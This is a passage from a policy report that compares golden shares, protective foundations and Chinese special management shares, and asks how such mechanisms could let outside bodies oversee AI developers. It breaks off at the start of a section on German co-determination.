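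A safety emergency at an AI developer would be much harder to recognise than a takeover bid. América Móvil announced its plans publicly, with a price, and KPN's foundation had twenty days to think. The first signs that a model is dangerous might be ambiguous test results known only to a few employees. KPN's foundation was also defending the company from an outsider, whereas a similar body at an AI developer might have to act against the managers who hold the information it needs.

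KPN's foundation may act against threats to the company's "continuity, independence or identity", which leaves the foundation to decide what counts as a threat. This works tolerably well because judges can compare a new takeover dispute with years of earlier ones, but they have almost no comparable cases on AI safety. An AI developer could instead list specific triggers, such as a serious incident or a written warning from an outside evaluator. A judge could check a list more easily, but it would miss some dangers, and a company that sets its own thresholds can raise them. One compromise would let the protective body act alone on the listed events and require an independent technical panel to agree within a few days in any other case.

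Extra votes would also be the wrong remedy, because they are cast at a shareholders' meeting, which Dutch listed companies must call 42 days in advance, and a developer can release a model in minutes. The body would need a direct power to halt a release, or to appoint a director with a decisive vote, as the Enterprise Chamber did at Nexperia. It would also need technical advisers in place beforehand. KPN's foundation appointed Rabobank as its financial adviser four weeks after it took the shares, which was soon enough for a takeover but would be too late for a model release.

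The power would also be difficult to end. A takeover threat ends when the bidder withdraws, but the body's concerns about a model could last for months, and temporary measures can last a long time, as Nexperia's owner has found. The documents could make the power expire after 90 days unless a court or arbitrator renewed it. That would protect the company from a body that refused to give up the power, but managers who disagreed with the body could wait for the 90 days to pass.

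## European state golden shares and the U.S. Steel copy

The Dutch minister who intervened at Nexperia used a law that could have applied to other companies. Governments that want lasting power over one company often hold a golden share, which lets them veto certain decisions. Britain made golden shares popular in the 1980s. The EU's Court of Justice later rejected most of those it examined, usually because they gave ministers too much discretion, but it upheld a Belgian version. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed giving the public a stake in AI developers, which would be a claim on profits but not necessarily a say over decisions.

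### Britain's special shares

When Britain sold its state companies in the 1980s, ministers feared that foreign buyers would take over those that mattered to defence or public services. They wrote limits on ownership into the companies' articles and kept one "special share" in each, usually with a face value of £1. This share meant that shareholders could not change the protected articles without the government's consent. According to Hansard (1985), the official record of the UK Parliament, foreigners could together own at most 15% of the voting shares in the aircraft maker British Aerospace (now BAE Systems), and every director had to be a British citizen.

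In March 2002 the British government agreed to abolish the ceiling on total foreign ownership, then 49.5%, and to give up its right to appoint a director, according to BAE Systems. The 15% limit for any single foreign shareholder, or group acting together, stayed in place, and a majority of the board, including the chief executive, still had to be British. If foreigners exceed a limit, they must transfer the shares to someone who is not foreign. If they don't, BAE Systems can have the shares sold and pass the proceeds to the former owner.

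Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002) describes almost identical changes at the engine maker, which also builds the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. The company's articles also restrict large disposals, which makes it harder for a foreign group that cannot buy the company to buy the reactor business instead. The special share still existed at the end of 2025, according to Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026). The government also keeps its special share in BAE Systems but has given up most of the others, including the one in the telephone company BT in 1997.

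Ministers have used these shares mainly to bargain. In December 1987 the oil company BP bid for Britoil, a former state company in which the Treasury held a special share. The Treasury let the takeover proceed after BP made promises about its business in Scotland. In 1989 the government waived its share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford agreed to buy Jaguar two days later. But in 1996 ministers said they would use their share to stop an American utility, Southern Company, from buying the electricity generator National Power, and no bid followed.

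BAE Systems came closest to a veto in October 2012, when it was negotiating a merger with EADS, the European group now called Airbus. The defence secretary, Philip Hammond, said publicly that he would block the merger if it did not meet Britain's conditions. The companies abandoned it within days, although by most accounts the cause was German opposition. The government is not publicly known to have refused consent at Rolls-Royce.

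A state's veto protects a company only while ministers are willing to use it. The British government that gave up its golden share in Jaguar belonged to the same party as the one that had created the share five years earlier. Private trustees can also change their minds, as those of Reuters did when they accepted Thomson's takeover, but unlike ministers they do not have to win elections or attract foreign investment to marginal constituencies.

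Britain also needs special shares less now. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or unwind takeovers on security grounds, and buyers must notify the government of many acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A British government could block a foreign takeover of an AI developer even if it held no share in the company.

### What the Court of Justice allows

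EU treaties let investors move capital freely between member states. A golden share can interfere with this freedom even if the government never uses it, because few investors will buy a large stake in a company if a minister can stop them from influencing it. The European Commission sued several governments on this ground. The European Court of Justice held that a government may restrict investment to protect an important public interest, such as security of energy supply, but only as far as necessary. Investors must be able to know in advance when the government may intervene, and to challenge the intervention in court.

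The court decided three of these cases on 4 June 2002. In one, Portugal had limited foreign ownership of privatised companies and required anyone who wanted more than 10% of the votes to get the finance minister's approval. The ownership limit discriminated against investors from other EU countries. The approval rule applied to everyone, but the court found that it still deterred investment. Portugal said it needed the rule to choose suitable partners for its companies and modernise its industry, but the court held that such economic aims could not justify a restriction.

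Belgium held golden shares in Distrigaz, a gas supplier, and in a company that ran gas pipelines. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold its pipelines or changed their use, and the minister could object. Two government representatives also attended each company's board meetings and could ask the minister to annul decisions that conflicted with national energy policy.

The court upheld these powers because of how Belgium had limited them. They served a defined public interest, keeping gas flowing in a crisis. The company did not need prior approval, and its decisions stood unless the minister opposed them within a strict time limit. He could intervene only over strategic assets such as the pipelines, and only if a decision threatened energy policy. He also had to give formal reasons, which the company could ask a judge to review.

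A third ruling that day shows that aiming to protect energy supplies was not enough on its own. France had that aim when it required investors to get approval before building up large stakes in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, but it lost because the rules did not say when the minister would refuse. Investors could not tell beforehand whether a purchase would be acceptable, and a judge would have had little basis for reviewing a refusal.

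In 2003 the court considered Britain's special share in BAA, which owned Heathrow and other airports. Hansard (1986) records the government's plan to limit any shareholder to 15% and to veto changes to that limit. BAA also needed the government's consent to sell certain airports. Britain argued that these restrictions were ordinary company law, since any company may put such terms in its articles. The court disagreed, because the government had used its public powers to impose them. Britain had not offered a public-interest reason for the restrictions, so it lost and gave up the share. Three years later a group led by Ferrovial, a Spanish construction company, bought BAA for about £10 billion.

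The Volkswagen ruling of 2007 extended the same reasoning to a law that did not create a golden share. Germany's Volkswagen Law of 1960 had three relevant parts:

- no shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned;
- major decisions needed more than 80% of the votes, instead of the usual 75%;
- the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board while they held shares.

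Lower Saxony held about 20% of the votes, so it could block any major decision, while an investor with 40% of the shares could cast no more votes than Lower Saxony. Germany said the law protected small shareholders and workers, who also elect part of the board. The court found no adequate explanation of why protecting them required a privileged position for public authorities. Germany repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the court's first judgment had found fault with the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony therefore still has its veto, but only while it owns enough shares.

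These rulings restrain governments, not private owners, so they do not prevent a founders' share like the one at Reuters. They have no force in the United States, but they can help an American designer because judges had to explain, case by case, what separates a limited public veto from an open-ended one.

### Effects on company value

Governments have often kept control of companies they privatised. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2009) examines such companies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An earlier version of the paper covered 141 of them from 1996 to 2000. At the end of that period, governments still controlled 62.4% of them, either as the largest shareholder or through special powers such as golden shares. Governments in civil-law countries, such as France and Italy, tended to keep large shareholdings, while those in common-law countries,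 such as Britain, typically used golden shares. When Bortolotti and Faccio counted both methods together, a country's legal tradition no longer predicted how much control its government kept.

A study that compares "government-controlled" companies with others can't easily isolate the effect of a veto, because it will group a British engine maker in which the state owns one £1 share with an Italian oil company in which the state owns 30%. The Italian government receives dividends, elects directors and might rescue the company if it failed, while a special share alone does not lead the British government to do any of these things.

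Most of the evidence concerns state ownership. *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?* (Borisova and Megginson, 2011) found that partly privatised companies' borrowing costs were about 0.0075 percentage points higher for each percentage point of ownership the government gave up. On that estimate, a company whose government sold a 20% stake would pay 0.15 points more, or $1.5 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Lenders presumably expect governments to rescue companies they own. *The Role of State and Foreign Owners in Corporate Risk-Taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013) examined 381 privatised companies in 57 countries and found that those with more state ownership took fewer risks.

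Neither result should apply to a golden share without a stake. Such a share does not commit the government to a rescue, so lenders have little reason to charge less. It is more likely to discourage bidders, which would cost shareholders something, though probably too little to detect in share prices, as with the Dutch protective foundation.

One study, *Government Ownership and Corporate Governance* (Borisova, Brockman and colleagues, 2012), does examine golden shares separately, using governance ratings of listed companies in 14 EU countries from 2003 to 2008. State ownership generally went with lower ratings, and golden shares were especially damaging. But governance ratings often penalise unequal voting rights, so part of the golden share result may be true by definition. A low rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a company is worth less. The effect on value is hard to isolate because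 governments keep golden shares mainly in defence companies and utilities, whose profits depend heavily on public contracts or regulated prices, and similar companies without a golden share are hard to find. The research therefore gives a reasonable idea of the effects of state ownership but provides very little evidence of how much a veto reduces a company's value.

### How Washington obtained its share

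The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for nearly $15 billion including debt. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister et al., 2025) describes how the two companies got approval. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on condition that the companies sign a security agreement with the government. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, and U.S. Steel issued a golden share. The share pays no dividend and is not transferable, but it lets the government appoint and remove one director and block specified decisions.

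Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant part of U.S. Steel's charter as it stood after the purchase. The company needs written consent to change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, delay the promised investment or buy a competing American business. It may not close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or most other plants before 18 June 2035, except temporarily or in an emergency. It also needs consent to cut employees' base salaries before June 2030, or to let its average price over six months fall below 85% of a market index. Anything it does without this consent is void. U.S. Steel has since restated its charter, so some of these terms may have changed.

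The charter gives the consent rights to Donald Trump or someone he designates while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) wrote that he holds the share. He designated William Kimmitt, an official at the Commerce Department, to exercise the consent rights and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer there, as the government's director. Each man's appointment ends if he leaves the government. Friedman and his colleagues describe the seat as one for an independent director, but Shapiro works for the government and is independent only of the companies.

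### The dispute over Granite City

The first reported use of the share came less than three months after the purchase. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that it would stop production there in November but continue to pay them. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow production to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

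Burritt later denied that Trump had vetoed anything. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he said the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen, but accepted that it would need approval to close a plant. In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, a reporter asked Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had used the share. He replied "A little bit" and described the government's approach as "noses in, fingers out".

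These accounts can all be true. If Lutnick threatened a veto and the company backed down, no formal veto was needed. The charter forbade idling the plant except temporarily, and U.S. Steel may have thought its plan complied because the workers would still be paid. A formal refusal might have led to a ruling on what the clause means, but the telephone call left no written reasons for anyone to challenge. The public learned of the call only because people talked to a newspaper.

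The workers benefited, at least for a while, though the rise in demand might have saved their jobs anyway. The clause protecting their plant expires in June 2027, eight years earlier than the one protecting most other plants. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) reports that U.S. Steel may still move work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the purchase. Alvin Velazquez, a labour law professor quoted there, thinks the share gives the union some leverage in wage talks but calls it a "wild card" under a president who is not consistently pro-union.

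Nippon Steel owns all of U.S. Steel, so the company has no share price from which to estimate the veto's cost. Burritt told Semafor, in *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), that the golden share had not altered his strategy, but he has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government that holds it. An analyst quoted in the Herald-Star's *Nippon Steel finalizes $15B takeover of U.S. Steel* (2025) approved of the purchase but warned that foreign investors might avoid the United States if they risked having its government as a partner.

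### U.S. Steel and the Belgian test

| | Belgian gas companies | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security of energy supply | National security, though the vetoes extend to pay and prices |
| Procedure | The company decides and the minister may object | The company must get written consent first |
| Time limit | Strict, and silence lets the decision stand | None in the published consent clause |
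| Reasons | The minister must give them formally | The published clause does not require any |
| Court review | Available | Untested |

U.S. Steel's golden share lists the decisions that require the holder's consent, and several of its vetoes have expiry dates. This gives investors more certainty than Portugal and France offered. But the list does not include the grounds on which the holder may refuse. Under the same clause, Trump could block a plant closure because it would weaken the supply of military steel or because it would happen just before an election in a state he wanted to win.

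The security agreement might contain deadlines or criteria, but according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, the companies have not published it. Trump's (2025) order allowing the purchase, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, also reserved the power to issue whatever further orders "shall in my judgment be necessary" for national security. American law largely shields a president's decisions about foreign takeovers from court review, but nobody has tested whether that protection covers a refusal under a company's charter. Based on what is public, the share would very probably fail the Belgian test.

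Britain's argument that its veto at BAA was a private arrangement would not have protected the U.S. Steel veto either. The U.S. Steel veto is in the company's charter, as a private arrangement would be, but the company adopted it because the government would otherwise have stopped the sale.

### The proposals for AI developers

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the federal government. The stake would have been worth nearly $43 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion at the time. SAN, a news site, reports that Sam Altman wanted other American developers to contribute 5% each to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. None had agreed, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress. The reported terms gave the government a share of the gains but no special control.

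Sanders wants the public to have both money from AI companies and control over them. His bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would make companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales give half their stock to a public fund. The president would nominate the fund's seven managers, and the Senate would confirm them. They could not sell the shares or use the fund to bail out AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). They would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Before the bill appeared, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each company's board.

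The payouts would be harder to fund than the bill's supporters suggest. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and wants it to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Because the fund could not sell shares, the money would have to come from dividends. Other shareholders would own the other half of the stock and would normally receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

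Half of the stock might also bring less control than it seems to. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about 25% of the votes on general matters because of the founders' Class F share. The bill would have to override that share, and probably also the rights of Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation to choose directors. It could then weaken two bodies that already guard the companies' missions to create a third, whose members would depend on the president and the Senate for their jobs.

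As far as is publicly known, neither proposal has become law or a signed agreement. SAN reported in July that Sanders's bill had not had a committee hearing, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it virtually no chance of passing. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Also in July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a government stake. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described OpenAI's 5% as a proposal and reported that Trump was now also open to a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia.

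### A claim on profits

The best argument for a public stake is that AI may make its owners extremely rich while other people lose their jobs. A stake would give the public part of the gains without requiring Congress to predict their size. The government's investment in the chipmaker Intel shows how well this can turn out. It paid $8.9 billion in August 2025 for shares that peaked at $61 billion and then fell by a third within weeks, to about $41 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. But this is one successful investment out of 43 deals.

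In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) supports a small government stake but worries that companies could use it to buy political protection. A government that owns part of a developer may hesitate to investigate it or hold it liable for harm. He would put the shares in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and would cap or suspend their voting rights.

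His design would keep officials from giving orders to developers, but it could not remove the public's financial interest in them. If a safety law made developers delay their best models and reduced the companies' value by 10%, a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion, which the government would hardly notice. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its annual payments would fall by about $100 a person. Voters who receive a cheque from AI companies might come to oppose such laws.

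A fair reply is that the government already takes a share of these companies' profits through the 21% corporate tax, and few people think this makes it incapable of regulating them. This reply works well for a stake of 5% but less well for one of 50%. It also raises the question of why the government needs shares at all, since a higher tax on AI profits could raise money without making it an owner. The main advantage of shares is that they gain value before a company earns any profit.

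A passive stake, however, would do nothing to make AI safer. Its holder could not stop a release or remove a director, and would share the profits from reckless decisions as well as careful ones. OpenAI's proposal is better judged as a way to distribute wealth than as a form of oversight.

### A veto over decisions

A golden share without a claim on profits avoids the financial conflict, because the government loses nothing when it blocks a profitable decision. It also costs the government little and lets investors keep their gains. A version that met the Belgian test might let a public agency block the sale of a developer to a foreign owner, the transfer of its most capable models abroad, or the release of a model that had failed a specified safety test. The company would decide first, and the agency would have, say, ten working days to object in writing. The company could challenge the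 objection before a judge cleared to see secret evidence.

The Belgian rules suit a sale or transfer better than a model release. A court can unwind the sale of a pipeline, but nobody can recall a model once its files have spread. For releases, the agency would need advance notice and an automatic pause until its deadline passed. That is closer to the prior approval the court objected to, though the pause would end if the agency did nothing.

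A more serious objection is that a government may not want what the safety mission requires. Lutnick said the answer to every disagreement at U.S. Steel had been "more production, more employment, more growth". In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China. A veto holder cannot directly force a company to release a model, but could withhold consent to an unrelated merger or investment until the company moved faster. A narrow list of vetoes would reduce this danger, as would giving them to an agency whose head the president could not easily dismiss.

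Limiting a government's formal veto would not stop it from applying informal pressure. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint. The government owned no shares in Nvidia and had no right to appoint its directors. It also has influence over AI developers, even without a golden share, because it controls export licences and is a customer. A published list of the government's powers, with deadlines and written reasons for using them, would at least let outsiders distinguish a lawful objection from a private threat.

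## ByteDance, Alibaba and the Chinese state's special shares

Chinese state bodies already hold a kind of golden share in subsidiaries of ByteDance, which created TikTok, and the e-commerce company Alibaba, both of which develop leading AI models. Officials call it a special management share. A state-backed fund or media company buys about 1% of a subsidiary and normally gets a board seat, and in some cases a say over what the subsidiary publishes. Public information about these shares mostly concerns news, video and TikTok's recommendation algorithm, with very little about the groups' AI models.

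### From state media to private platforms

Xi Jinping, China's leader, included special shares in a reform programme in 2013. *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, a Wall Street Journal report (Wei, 2023), describes the original aim as letting the state sell its majority holdings in media companies without losing all control. According to the corporate data firm Sayari (2026), a government fund would keep a small stake while the company grew with Chinese and foreign money. British ministers had used special shares in much the same way in the 1980s. But Chinese regulators soon applied the idea to companies that the state had never owned.

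In May 2016 China's media regulator urged the largest video sites, including Alibaba's Youku, to sell between 1% and 10% of their shares to state media groups. *China Mandates State-Private Management Model to Censor the Internet* (Li, 2016) reports that the buyers would screen programmes before release and have a say in investments and senior appointments. Until then, officials had mostly censored online video after it appeared. One industry commentator said the government could not punish private sites every day, or close them at will, without provoking a backlash.

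A regulation that took effect in June 2017 gave the policy a legal basis. Companies need a licence to provide news online, and providers "meeting conditions" must accept a special management share. The text, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), leaves the details to separate rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It does not specify the size of the stake, the rights it carries or the grounds on which the state's director may refuse a proposal.

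One early trial involved Tiexue, a small website for military enthusiasts. In August 2017 People.cn, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, agreed to buy 1.5% of the company for about $1 million, 27% below the market price. People.cn also took over censoring Tiexue's content (Xu, *People's Daily Buys Stake in Tiexue Technology, Takes Over Its Content Censoring*, 2017). It would have representatives on the company's board and its editorial board (Caixin, *People’s Daily Pumps Up Military-Enthusiast Portal*, 2017).

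The policy reached a major platform in April 2020, when a state vehicle invested in a key subsidiary of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Yang and Goh (2021) report that the vehicle received 1% of the shares and the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The vehicle belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up in 2016.

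### The stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary

A year later the same fund invested in Beijing ByteDance Technology through WangTouZhongWen, a company the fund owned jointly with state broadcaster China Media Group and the Beijing city government's investment arm. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) dates the deal to 30 April 2021.

The holder paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its 1%. KrASIA reports that the subsidiary was raising its registered capital, the amount its owners commit to pay in, from 10 million to 200 million yuan. One percent of 200 million is 2 million, so the state paid face value. ByteDance as a whole was worth well over $100 billion, and 1% of that would have cost more than $1 billion.

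That comparison exaggerates the discount, because the state bought a stake in a subsidiary rather than in the group. Chinese internet groups with foreign investors usually keep their licences in a Chinese-owned company and use contracts to pass its profits to a parent abroad. A share in the licence holder may therefore represent little of the group's value. Even so, neither side seems to have treated the deal as a financial investment.

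WangTouZhongWen appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The *Financial Times* obtained company documents that set out his powers, in an article republished by the NZ Herald:

- Wu could vote on business strategy, investments, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives.
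- The company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is responsible for content.
- He could chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.
- He could call a board meeting whenever he wanted.

The other two directors could outvote Wu on some matters, so he did not have a general veto. Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang described the rights more broadly in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, saying the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo let the state veto important corporate decisions. Wu had much more power over content. People close to the subsidiary told Wei that the state's director can veto content on its apps, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

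The Chinese state uses its special shares to keep content acceptable to the party, while the trustees of *The Economist* use nearly the same legal right to protect journalists from a powerful owner. A developer that gave an outside body a veto over its head of safety would therefore need to choose the body's members as carefully as it worded the veto.

ByteDance told Wei that the subsidiary had to accept the arrangement to get licences for its social media apps. The company says the subsidiary has no influence over its global operations, and in 2022 it removed "ByteDance" from the subsidiary's name. But people involved in policy discussions told Wei that officials also wanted a say in what happened to TikTok's algorithm, which the US government might have forced ByteDance to sell. Consistent with that account, the state's director by March 2023 was an official from the CAC bureau that oversees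 data security and algorithms.

### Alibaba and the question of AI models

State bodies took stakes in two Alibaba subsidiaries. In September 2022 a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1% of Youku Film and Television and appointed Jin Jun, a manager from the media group, to Youku's board. The internet fund then bought 1% of a second subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*, based on business records, dates that purchase to December 2022, while Daily Maverick (2023), citing a corporate database, gives 4 January 2023. Lujiao's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

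Less detail has been published about the powers of the directors at Youku and Lujiao than about those at ByteDance. The *Financial Times* noted that the government's rights were unclear in many of these deals. Some state directors may not have Wu's power over the editor.

It is also unconfirmed whether any of the three subsidiaries develops AI models. ByteDance described its subsidiary as the licence holder for Douyin and the news app Toutiao, and did not mention its Doubao models. Lujiao seems more likely to develop models, since business records list its main focus as "research and experimentation", according to Sawt Beirut. But registry descriptions can be very broad, and two people involved told the *Financial Times* that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Youku and UCWeb, a web browser. Alibaba developed its Qwen models in its cloud computing business. The state probably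 bought into companies that distribute content rather than those that train models.

A director of one subsidiary votes only on that subsidiary's decisions. If ByteDance trains its models in another company, the state's director has no formal vote on the training, though he might influence what a chatbot inside Douyin may tell users. An American developer that gave a guardian rights over a single subsidiary would leave a similar gap, since managers could move sensitive work elsewhere in the group.

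### DeepSeek and other AI developers

State money is now common in Chinese AI. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), citing the data firm PitchBook, reports that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. Most such investments probably carry no special powers. In Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* (2022), Zhang wrote that the internet fund had invested in more than 40 technology companies, including the AI company SenseTime, and that most of the deals did not appear to be golden shares.

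DeepSeek, the developer whose low-cost chatbot drew worldwide attention in early 2025, may be an exception. It first took money from outside investors in June 2026, in a round of about 51 billion yuan that included about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Companies such as Tencent invested through a partnership that Liang runs and received no votes. According to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, only the National AI Industry Investment Fund invested directly and received voting rights. It could also sell at any time, while the others had to wait five years. Reuters could not verify these terms when they first emerged, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

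The fund invested about 980 million yuan. At the reported valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion, that would buy about 0.25% of DeepSeek, while Liang kept about 84% control. If the fund has only ordinary votes, it cannot block any decision. A veto would require a separate agreement, and none is public. CIW also mentions a "seat" for the state, but the terms it attributes to *Forbes* (a direct investment, votes and no waiting period) do not include one.

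DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The new investors included the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). They too invested through a holding partnership and received no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). The same article says DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. A prospectus would probably show what rights the national fund has.

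### Why the share's effect is hard to measure

There seems to be no published study of how special management shares affect share prices, regulation or companies' conduct. The usual method would be an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. *Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Control Shift in SOEs* (2025) applies this method to a reform that moved control of state-owned companies from government agencies to the party. Those companies already belonged to the state, so their investors' reaction is weak evidence of how investors respond when a private company gains its first state director. An event study of the special shares would also be difficult because the stakes often became known through business records and press leaks instead of a dated announcement.

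Research on venture capital is a closer comparison in one respect, because it covers private companies. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a review of the field, reports that companies backed by partly state-owned fund managers were more likely to list on a stock exchange, whereas backing from wholly state-owned managers seemed to reduce a company's chances of success. State connections may help a company through China's heavily regulated listing process, or partly state-owned funds may choose better companies. But a venture fund invests substantial sums in the hope of a return, which the holder of ByteDance's 2-million-yuan share did not need to do.

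Weibo's experience shows that a state director does not make a company immune from punishment. Zhang points out that the CAC fined the company 44 times between January and November 2021, although a CAC-backed entity had been entitled to a board seat since the year before. The fines came to just over $2 million. The CAC fined Weibo again that December and publicly reprimanded its executives, and the shares fell by almost 10% that day. One company's experience is not enough to tell whether there would have been more or fewer fines without the director.

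The larger difficulty is that the state can influence the same companies in many other ways. Suppose Douyin removed twice as many political videos in the year after Wu's appointment. Wu might have caused the change, but ByteDance also needed to keep its news licence and had just seen regulators fine Alibaba heavily and stop the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group. Party committees inside companies are another means of influence. According to research by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, cited by Wei, 37% of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen had written such committees into their charters by 2022, up from 6% in 2018.

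The claims about TikTok have the same problem. China restricted exports of recommendation technology in August 2020, eight months before the state bought its stake in ByteDance, so it could already obstruct a sale of the algorithm. Since 2023, the CAC has required security assessments and algorithm filings for AI services offered to the public that could influence opinion.

Comparing platforms with and without a state director could make the share look more or less powerful than it is. The state chose the platforms with the most influence over public opinion, which it would have watched closely anyway, so some of the difference may not come from the share. Platforms without a state director also know they could be next and may adjust their behaviour in advance, which would shrink the difference.

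### Oversight and political control

Zhang sets out the case for the shares before criticising it. A state director learns about a company's plans early and can object in private, which may cost investors less than a sudden investigation. Her example is Didi, a ride-hailing company that listed in New York in June 2021 after ignoring the CAC's advice to review its cybersecurity first. The CAC announced an investigation within days, and Didi eventually had to leave the exchange. A state director might have stopped the listing before anyone bought Didi's shares.

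She doubts that this would work reliably. Directors deal with large corporate decisions, while regulators mostly object to daily operations such as the handling of users' data or the treatment of drivers. Agencies also compete with one another, so a director from one cannot promise that another will not intervene. Her first objection is weaker for ByteDance, where the director's control over the editor and the safety committee extends to daily decisions about content. It still applies to matters outside the director's specific powers.

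Objections to the shares concern how the state obtains them and how little limits their use. Wei reports that a company has little choice but to sell when a government body asks for a stake. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025), the researcher Angela Xiao Wu describes something closer to a bargain, in which private platforms gave up some decision-making power to obtain the news streams they needed for their business. But the news organisations are majority state-owned and the state also issues the licences, so the platforms had no alternative. Wu also says the shares ended up limiting the companies' opportunities abroad.

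The 2017 regulation sets no deadline for a state director's objection, requires no reasons and gives the company no procedure for challenging it. The share would therefore fail the EU test that Belgium's vetoes passed. A company might find it easier to challenge a refused licence, which is an official act, than a director's vote, though few companies would sue a regulator they depend on.

The state director's powers at ByteDance fit political control better than information gathering, because a director there mainly to gather information would not need to approve the editor. The low price the state paid is a poor guide to what such a share would cost elsewhere, since Chinese companies accept that price to keep their licences. An American state body or trust without that leverage would have only the rights in the company's charter.

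The most useful feature of the special share for an AI developer is early access to information. An outside director who can call a board meeting and lead a safety committee could learn of a dangerous test result before a release. The 5% stake OpenAI discussed with Washington would not by itself provide that access. A developer could adopt these director's rights without the control over content. It would also need to publish the director's powers and have someone other than the government choose the director.

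## Volkswagen and German co-determination

Under German co-determination law, employees of the largest companies elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. This right is relevant to AI because a developer's staff may learn of a dangerous model before any trustee, regulator or investor does.

Economists have measured with unusual care how worker directors affect wages and investment, but they know far less about whether these directors protect people outside the company. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company cheated on emissions tests, so having worker directors does not guarantee that protection.

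### Seats on the supervisory board

Addison and Schnabel (2009), in *Worker Directors*, describe three sets of rules, which depend on a company's size and industry.

| Company | Employees' share of seats | Who can break a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 employees | One third | Ties between the two sides cannot arise |
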